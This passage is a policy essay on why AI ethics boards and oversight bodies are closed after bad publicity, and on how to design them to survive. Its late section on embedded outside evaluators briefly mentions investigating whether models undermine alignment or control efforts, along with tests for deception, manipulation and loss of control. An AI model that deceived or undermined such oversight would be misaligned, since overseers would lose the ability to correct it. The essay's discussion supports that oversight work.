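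Axon followed the board's earlier advice on face recognition for longer. It gave up the idea of using face recognition in its body cameras in 2019 and kept to that decision for about six years, more than three of them after most of the board's members had left. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that use it. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting. Rick Smith called the test "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch.

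People outside Axon are still asking for legislation on armed drones. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) warned in June that there was "precious little time" to regulate them. In November Axon agreed a $1.2 billion deal to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Axon promotes those drones as a way to respond faster to emergencies, and the deal is not evidence that it has revived the Taser drone. But it gives the company a much larger role in supplying police drones than it had when the board resigned.

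### What studies of government agencies found

Political scientists have counted how often government agencies end, but not how often publicity ends them. Many long thought that agencies hardly ever ended. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of 421, or about 6%, had gone.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that comparing the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 misses every agency the government created and closed in between. That gap is serious here because the comparison would miss a board that lasted three weeks.

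David Lewis instead used the government's manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 (59%) had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's article prints 62%. He counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, so the work of many "dead" agencies continued elsewhere.

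Lewis then estimated what raised or lowered an agency's hazard rate, meaning its chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then.

| Circumstance | Estimated effect on the hazard rate |
|---|---|
| The president's party differs from that of the president when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
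| A law created the agency, rather than an executive decision | About half as high |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear effect |

An agency was in the greatest danger when one party had created it while controlling both the White House and Congress, and the other party then won both. This more than tripled the risk. Lewis argues that opponents who fail to prevent an agency's creation wait and try again when they gain power. One of his examples is the Office of Technology Assessment, which a newly Republican Congress closed.

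Lewis expected large agencies to be harder to close, and he used a separate budget line as a rough sign of size. The estimate pointed in that direction but was too uncertain to rely on.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) examines how an agency's age affects its vulnerability. An older theory held that new agencies are the most vulnerable and become safer each year as they build up supporters. Carpenter and Lewis proposed instead that politicians create an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or loyal, and learn about it mainly from rare bad events such as scandals and disasters. After each event, politicians revise their estimate of how much trouble the agency will cause.

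Politicians end the agency once that estimate passes a threshold, which is higher when closure would cost more. Because closure is very hard to undo, it is worth waiting to learn more, so the threshold is a little above the cost of closure alone. The risk of closure should therefore start near zero, when politicians have learned nothing, rise as they find out which agencies are bad, and fall again once most of those are gone.

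The data roughly fitted this. They removed temporary agencies and a few others from Lewis's list, which left 398. Of these, 227 (57%) had ended. The risk of ending was low at first and peaked at about five years. In one of their statistical models, they estimated a parameter at 0.74, and a value below 1 means that the risk rises and then falls, rather than only falling. Agencies were also less likely to end when the government's deficit was high, which makes sense if closing an agency costs money in the short run.

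### Whether this applies to small new boards

Lewis's percentages do not apply to these cases. He left out bodies that only gave advice, as well as programs and offices too small for the manual, and he recorded survival in whole years. His data do not cover company boards such as Google's council, and neither the Pentagon's market nor the disinformation board is the kind of body he counted.

The reasoning behind the numbers applies to small advisory boards better than the numbers themselves do. Politicians give a new agency time because closing it is expensive and hard to reverse. Closing a council that is only a list of eight people in a blog post costs a company almost nothing, and the company can always announce another, so one bad week may be enough to end it. By this reasoning, small advisory boards should be in most danger at the start rather than in their fifth year, although Carpenter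 and Lewis did not test their model on such bodies.

The sponsors of the Pentagon market, the newsroom study and the disinformation board all gave up their projects while the party that had started them still held the White House. A change of party therefore explains little about the fast cancellations.

Turnover seems to matter more for bodies and programs that survive the first month. *What NSF funding cuts could mean for misinformation research at UW* (Hernandez, 2025) reports that the NSF ended more than 400 grants related to misinformation, disinformation or diversity in late April 2025, three months into a new administration. The NSF had kept supporting Truthy through the attacks of 2014, but now it was cutting off much of the wider field.

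A large staff may also help a body survive. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 international organisations over two centuries to see which features helped them survive. Only the size of the secretariat, the permanent staff, had a statistically significant effect. A large staff can lobby governments, find new tasks and explain what the organisation does. Most of the boards in these cases had nobody to do this work.

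### Traits of the bodies that ended and lasted

The table compares seven cases. It omits Samaritans Radar, the Reddit experiment and the Alameda spraying test because the main complaint in each was that nobody had asked the people affected, and a longer history or a bigger budget would not have resolved that. It includes the newsroom study because that study and Truthy faced the same critic.

| Body or program | Age when attacked | Money or staff | Published work | Allies | Legal basis | Result |
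|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon forecasting market | 26 months of research, not yet open | Research grants to two small firms | No forecasts | A few, a day or two late | Agency program | Ended |
| FCC newsroom study | About two years of planning | About $467,000 | Plan and literature review | One commissioner, briefly | Agency program | Ended |
| Google's AI ethics council | Days | Unpaid members | None | Some of its own members | Company blog post | Ended |
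| Disinformation Governance Board | Two months | One full-time employee | None | Few outside the administration | Department's charter | Ended |
| Truthy | About four years | $919,917 in grants | Many papers | Computing societies, universities, two members of Congress | Research grant | Continued |
| Axon's AI ethics board | About four years | Not known | Public reports | EFF, a shareholder foundation | Company's operating principles | Drone paused, board replaced |
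| US AI testing center | 29 months | At least $10 million a year | Model assessments | Members of both parties, OpenAI | Department's decision | Continued, but largely stopped publishing |

The three bodies in the lower rows were the oldest, but this is weak evidence that age helped them survive. If age made no difference, the three survivors out of seven would be the three oldest with a probability of 1 in 35, or about 3%. But the seven are not a random sample, because Truthy and Axon's board were included on the basis that they were already known not to have simply folded. The testing center was also only three months older than the forecasting market. Axon's board is a doubtful survivor, since the company had replaced it by September. If it counts as ended, one of the two oldest bodies moves to the other group and the pattern mostly disappears.

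Age also can't be separated from the other traits. The older bodies had also published more and found more allies, probably because publishing takes time and allies need something to defend. Any or all of the three could explain why some sponsors held. Money shows a weaker pattern, since the newsroom study had about half of Truthy's total and had produced almost nothing. None of the seven was a statutory body, so the table can't show whether a law would have helped. The best evidence on that is Lewis's estimate that creation by statute roughly halved the risk, but it comes from full-sized agencies.

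A few cases can rule out some explanations. Truthy continued through two waves of national coverage, a commissioner's op-ed and a congressional investigation, so an attack of that size does not have to end a program. Axon's board lost its role after four years of work, so a good record is not enough to protect a board that its sponsor can replace at will.

A proper test would need a list of advisory bodies, including forgotten ones, compiled without regard to how they ended, with the date of any attack on each. Carpenter and Lewis proposed a similar test for agencies in 2004 but did not carry it out. Their theory implies that agencies should end soon after a visible failure, and they suggested collecting data on scandals, congressional hearings and media reports to see whether these predict when agencies end.

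## How an AI safety body could be built to withstand a sudden attack

When critics attacked Google's council and the disinformation board, neither had anything to show reporters, and their sponsors could close them with a short note. A founder can address some of these weaknesses before launch, often at little expense. The measures below range from writing the mandate to agreeing on how the body may be closed. Nobody has tested them experimentally, so which cases they might have changed is an educated guess.

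### A mandate that critics can check

The mandate should be public by the day of the announcement, with limits specific enough for a hostile reader to check. "The board may not ask a company to remove a post" is a much better limit than "The board will protect free speech", because people disagree about what protects speech, but a single leaked email could prove that the board had asked for a removal. The mandate should also cover who receives the body's advice, whether anyone has to follow it, and how long the body will last.

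Publishing a charter would have helped the disinformation board most, because DHS had one and did not publish it. Publication would also have started the argument about technology companies sooner. A founder who is reluctant to publish a clause should probably rewrite it.

Published examples need as much care as rules. Before launch, a founder could give every public page to a critic of the project and ask for the worst headline the critic could honestly write. Such a reader would have found the example of Yasser Arafat's assassination on the Pentagon market's sample screen within minutes. Deleting that example would still have left forecasts of US military casualties, which the designers wanted. A clearer mandate would have done little to protect Google's council, because the petitioners objected to one of its members.

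### Talking to critics and the people affected

A founder could list the people whom the body will affect and those who could stop it, speak to each before the launch, and record what changed as a result. Posting a notice is not enough, since the FCC's notice about its newsroom study drew three comments. A company council's list should include employees, and a government board's should include civil liberties groups and the legislators who control its funding.

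The Alameda spraying test would have benefited most clearly, because its researchers asked the museum but not the city. The Pentagon could also have helped its case with little effort by answering Senator Wyden's letter about the market.

Consultation warns opponents early. If DHS had shown its charter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation in March 2022, the group would probably have advised against creating the board. The advice would have been unwelcome but useful, because DHS could have redesigned or dropped the board in private. But no amount of consultation would have satisfied campaigners who oppose geoengineering itself.

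### Choosing and replacing members

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) say in *How to design an AI ethics board* that choosing the first members is particularly important, because a mistake can threaten the whole board. They suggest leaving the choice to a formation committee with enough time and expertise. Meta used such a committee for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, whereas Axon's directors appointed the company's AI ethics board themselves. The board can choose later members itself, so that the company cannot gradually change the board's direction.

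Under the proposal by Schuett and colleagues, removing a board member would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. The substance of a member's decisions would not be grounds for removal.

If Google's council had needed the votes of two-thirds of a member's colleagues to remove that member, removing Kay Coles James would have taken four votes, because she had six colleagues after Alessandro Acquisti withdrew. Luciano Floridi had recommended removing her, Joanna Bryson preferred to argue with her, and nobody knows how the other four would have voted. James had broken no code since her appointment, so a strict reading would have kept her on. The rule would have spared Google's executives the decision, but employees could then have demanded that Google change the rule.

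The founder should also settle conflicts of interest at this stage, for example by barring a director from decisions about a former employer for two years. Such a rule might have protected Collin Burns at the US AI testing center if officials were worried about bias, but not if the White House objected to anyone from Anthropic.

### Money in advance

A sponsor that funds a body year by year can cut off its funding without announcing anything. If the sponsor instead hands over several years' money at the start, ideally to a separate legal entity, it saves nothing by closing the body. Advisory boards can be cheap. Axon paid each member of its board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and the board had two official meetings a year, according to Schuett and colleagues. For twelve members, that comes to at most $180,000 a year before travel.

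Setting money aside does not help much if the sponsor can still cancel the work, as the FCC did with its newsroom study. Money would not have saved Google's council in its first nine days either, though a small paid staff could have answered questions. US agencies can rarely set money aside in this way, because federal law generally forbids them to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. Paying members can also make them reluctant to criticise the sponsor.

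### A right to publish

The body also needs a written right to publish its findings without the sponsor's approval. Sponsors will reasonably want to withhold some details, such as instructions for a cyberattack, so the agreement should list the categories they may redact, set a deadline for redactions, and let the body tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it affected the conclusions. The body should also keep copies of its reports on its own website, since the old board's reports seem to have disappeared from Axon's site.

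The US AI testing center needed this measure most, because it kept testing models after it had largely stopped publishing the results. But a White House order would probably have overridden an internal promise from the Commerce Department, so the center would have needed a law.

A right to publish doesn't help a body that closes before it has found anything. A new body could protect itself a little by publishing something small within its first month, such as a two-page note on one narrow question, so that its defenders would have something to cite, as Truthy's defenders did.

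### The first 72 hours

The Pentagon cancelled its market within about a day of the senators' press conference, and DHS took five days to produce a fact sheet. An AI safety body therefore needs to write its answers before it launches and authorize someone to give them without clearing every sentence. It also needs a second spokesperson in case the first becomes the target, as Nina Jankowicz did.

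Under a reasonable plan, the spokesperson would send reporters the body's mandate and short answers to the worst plausible accusations within four hours of the triggering story. Within a day, whoever can close the body would get a one-page account of which accusations are true. On the second day, the members would meet, and outsiders who had agreed in advance to defend the body would speak to the press. By the end of the third day, the sponsor would announce any changes. The members need the power to call that meeting themselves, because Schuett and colleagues warn that a board without this power will respond badly to emergencies.

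The Pentagon market's designers had some good answers, such as how small the first test and the bets would be. But if a reporter had asked whether people could bet on American casualties, the truthful answer would have been yes. Prepared answers can't refute a true accusation, so a founder should decide beforehand which parts of the project to give up. The FCC dropped the newsroom interviews from its study only after eleven days, and by then many critics wanted the whole study cancelled.

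Quick answers can also be bad ones, like the opt-out list that Samaritans publicised a day after launching Radar.

### A rule against hasty closure

Even a well-prepared body may have a sponsor that just wants the story to end. The last measure lets the sponsor stop the work immediately but makes permanent closure slower. A charter could put it like this:

> For 12 months after announcing the body, the sponsor may suspend it once, for up to 60 days, and may amend this charter after giving members 14 days to comment. The sponsor may not weaken this rule. In that period, the sponsor may abolish the body only if it publishes its reasons, and any reply from the members, 30 days in advance. During a suspension, members keep their seats, budget and records, and may meet and speak publicly. Work resumes when the suspension ends, unless the sponsor has given notice of abolition.

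The final sentence is the most important because it makes the work restart by default. In the four cases that began with a pause, the work never resumed, perhaps partly because somebody would have had to order the restart and take the blame.

On 4 April 2019, Google could have used the rule to suspend its council until 3 June. The council would have missed its first meeting, but Google would have had two months to publish its criteria for choosing members, write a rule on removing them and replace Acquisti. The petitioners would probably have kept up the pressure throughout.

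Google could also have given notice on 4 April and closed the council on 4 May. Its written reason might have been the one it actually gave, that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment". The draft allows this, which is a serious flaw, so it needs one more line:

> The reasons must explain what the body did wrong or why nobody needs its work, which amendments the sponsor considered, and who will do the work instead.

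This would have been awkward for Google. The council had done nothing wrong, removing one member was an obvious change to make, and the draft policy on face recognition still needed outside criticism. Executives could have written an answer, but members and reporters would have had a month to criticize it in detail.

The rule could not have made members stay, and a few more resignations might have left no council to restart. Nobody could have forced Google to obey its own rule, either. But a broken promise gives critics something specific to complain about, as Axon found when it announced its Taser drones without consulting its ethics board. The rule would probably have delayed the end of Google's council and made the company explain itself, but more likely than not the council would still have closed.

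Such a rule would have changed very little at DHS in 2022, because the department came close to following it when it paused its board on 18 May and held a review. On 18 July, one day past the sixty-day mark, the reviewers concluded that the department did not need the board.

### Stronger legal forms

Legal or financial arrangements can insulate a body by making it harder for its sponsor to close it or remove its members. Advance funding and a rule against hasty closure are mild forms of insulation. Stronger forms place the body outside the sponsor, give it control over the sponsor, or establish it by law.

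Meta's Oversight Board is legally separate from the company. Meta put money into a trust, starting with $130 million in 2019, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the members for three-year terms, which can be renewed twice. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other such board that could make binding decisions.

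Facebook's Oversight Board survived a serious test early on. Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account in January 2021, and that May the board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date. Trump's supporters and opponents both criticized the ruling. Closing the board would have been awkward for Facebook, which had spent years setting it up and could not simply take back the money in the trust that funded it.

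But Meta kept a good deal of control. It can decline to add money when the trust runs low, and the board's advice on general policy does not bind it. In January 2025 the company ended its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. Schuett and colleagues point out that even a binding ruling has limited force, because a company that defies one faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. They expect few companies to make a commitment as strong as agreeing to binding rulings.

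OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power, since it controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but giving few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was willing to hire them. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

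Unlike the members of Google's council, the directors had started this fight themselves. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI found that they had the legal authority to do what they did, though they had acted in haste and without a full inquiry. But most of the company's value depended on employees, and no charter could have stopped them from leaving. The board therefore needed allies and prepared answers as well as formal control, and a fuller explanation on the Friday might have won over some of the staff.

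A statute may protect a body without protecting its members. *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the White House dismissed the entire National Science Board on Friday 24 April 2026, leaving the foundation with no board, director or deputy director. The White House gave no reason until Monday afternoon. The law gives board members six-year terms but does not limit the president's reasons for removing them.

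Congress could restrict the president's power to fire the board's members, but the courts might not uphold it. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a similar restriction on firing the head of the federal consumer finance agency. That official could enforce the law against companies, so the courts might be more likely to accept one for a board that mostly advises.

Many other federal advisers have lost their committees altogether. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) describes how an email ended a 14-person committee on long COVID, effective immediately, before its first meeting. The article cites a count in *Nature* of more than 100 science-focused committees terminated in Trump's second term. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 in 2025 alone. The White House called the committees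 "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" but did not explain individual closures.

As far as is known, publicity did not cause these closures, but they show the limits of procedural rules. A 1972 law already requires federal advisory committees to have a charter and a balanced membership, and to hold most meetings in public. Those rules govern how a committee works, and they do little to restrain an administration that wants fewer committees. Many of the closures were also given the same explanation, which is a good reason to demand a separate one for each.

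### Outside evaluators in late 2026

AI companies have recently started inviting in existing organisations instead of creating councils. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see that information and share their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance and decides what falls into them.

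The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

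On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but the conclusion was fairly mild, and nobody yet knows how a seriously damaging one would affect the arrangement.

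The missing evidence matters because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they cannot inspect. The November assessment fell well short of that standard. Redaction can be lighter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, identified any redactions that mattered to its conclusions and reported no others. That pilot covered the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, and information about this may be less useful to competitors than details of how a company speeds up its research.

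A month before METR's access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it had too few staff and close ties to people at Anthropic, and because the company could revoke any authority METR had. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside banks, but banks do not have the power to remove their examiners.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Ties like these could easily become a news story that sets off an attack. Disclosing them does not remove the conflict of interest, but it makes it harder for a reporter to present them as a secret.

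METR also depends less on one sponsor than Google's council did. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, so Anthropic has no fee to cut. Companies do give METR access to their models and free use of them, which they could withdraw. But METR works with several companies and would still exist if one ended its access.

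OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will investigate whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

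Safety researchers complained that OpenAI's new safety program fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this.

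An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer cannot cancel that requirement in response to bad publicity. But the law gives less protection to any particular auditor. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, an auditor who annoys a client could lose the next contract.

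The public may also see only part of each audit. A similar law in California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents they publish, as long as they describe what they removed.

| Arrangement | What the company can redact | What the company can stop |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | METR's access, but not publication of its findings |
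| Four assessors at OpenAI | Confidential information, and it can request delays | Work outside the agreed scope, and any renewal |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably trade secrets and security details | Not the requirement itself, which legislators could repeal or a court could strike down |

A notice period would make the two voluntary arrangements much sturdier. Anthropic could promise, for example, not to withdraw METR's access without six months' notice and published reasons. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A notice period would fit well in that proposal.

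### The case against protecting these bodies

Critics of a new body are sometimes right, and protecting it would then keep a bad project going. Samaritans Radar, for example, was probably breaking the law. The people it monitored had no vote in the charity and no contract with it, and publicity was their quickest way to stop it. A sponsor committed to resisting publicity would have had to resist their objections too.

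A useless oversight body can also do harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may look for risks less carefully if they rely on a board to find them. The technology writer Adam Greenfield told MIT Technology Review that the end of Google's council was perhaps for the best, because it had only been a fig leaf. If Google had committed to keeping that council for five years, the council might have spent that time reassuring people about products it had barely examined.

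Insulating a government body also takes power away from voters. People elect a new administration partly to change what agencies do, and a body that the old administration made permanent can prevent that change. A rule that protects a body its founders like would also protect one that their opponents create. Some critics on the left opposed the disinformation board for a similar reason.

These objections rule out making a new body permanent, but they are weaker against a delay of a month or two, because the draft rule lets the sponsor suspend the work on the first day. Samaritans did roughly this when it stopped its monitoring at once and took longer to decide whether to close the service for good.

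The right amount of protection also depends on how much a body could harm people. A council that only gives advice does little harm if it keeps operating through a two-month argument, so a founder can give it fairly strong protection, but a program that monitors or deceives people should be easy to stop.

The bodies that most need protection from their sponsors are those that can block something valuable, such as a product launch, but these can also do the most damage if badly run. Jake Metcalf, who researches technology ethics, told MIT Technology Review that companies are comfortable with ethics as the daily work of reducing harm but "terrified" of judgments about whether to drop a whole product line. Companies may therefore offer generous protection mainly to bodies that are unlikely to trouble them.

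### Reviews, expiry dates and removal for cause

Scheduled reviews can help identify ineffective bodies. The charter could set one for the ninth month and define failure in advance, for example as publishing nothing or recommending nothing that the sponsor had not already adopted. Critics would then know when somebody had to answer them. But somebody has to choose the reviewers, and two competent reviews can disagree, as the two at DHS did in August 2022. It may also be difficult to tell a good evaluator from a poor one. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

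An expiry date means that people who want a body to continue must argue for it. Under the 1972 law, most federal advisory committees end after two years unless the government renews them. This is a fairly painless way to end a body that should not have existed. But it also lets the sponsor of a good body end it quietly, because letting an agreement lapse attracts less attention than cancelling it. After an embarrassing report from Apollo Research or Transluce, OpenAI could decline to arrange another pilot instead of dismissing them. Evaluators who hope for renewal may also soften their findings as the date approaches. A longer term, or a duty to publish reasons for not renewing, would reduce both problems but not remove them.

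Allowing removal only for cause lets a sponsor dismiss a member for misconduct but not for unwelcome advice. This rule is harder to apply to members who have done nothing wrong but whom many people think unsuitable. James's opponents, for example, objected to positions she had taken before Google appointed her. If those positions counted as cause, almost any controversial member would be at risk from the next petition. Otherwise, her critics would have had to wait for her term to end, and some would presumably have attacked the council instead.
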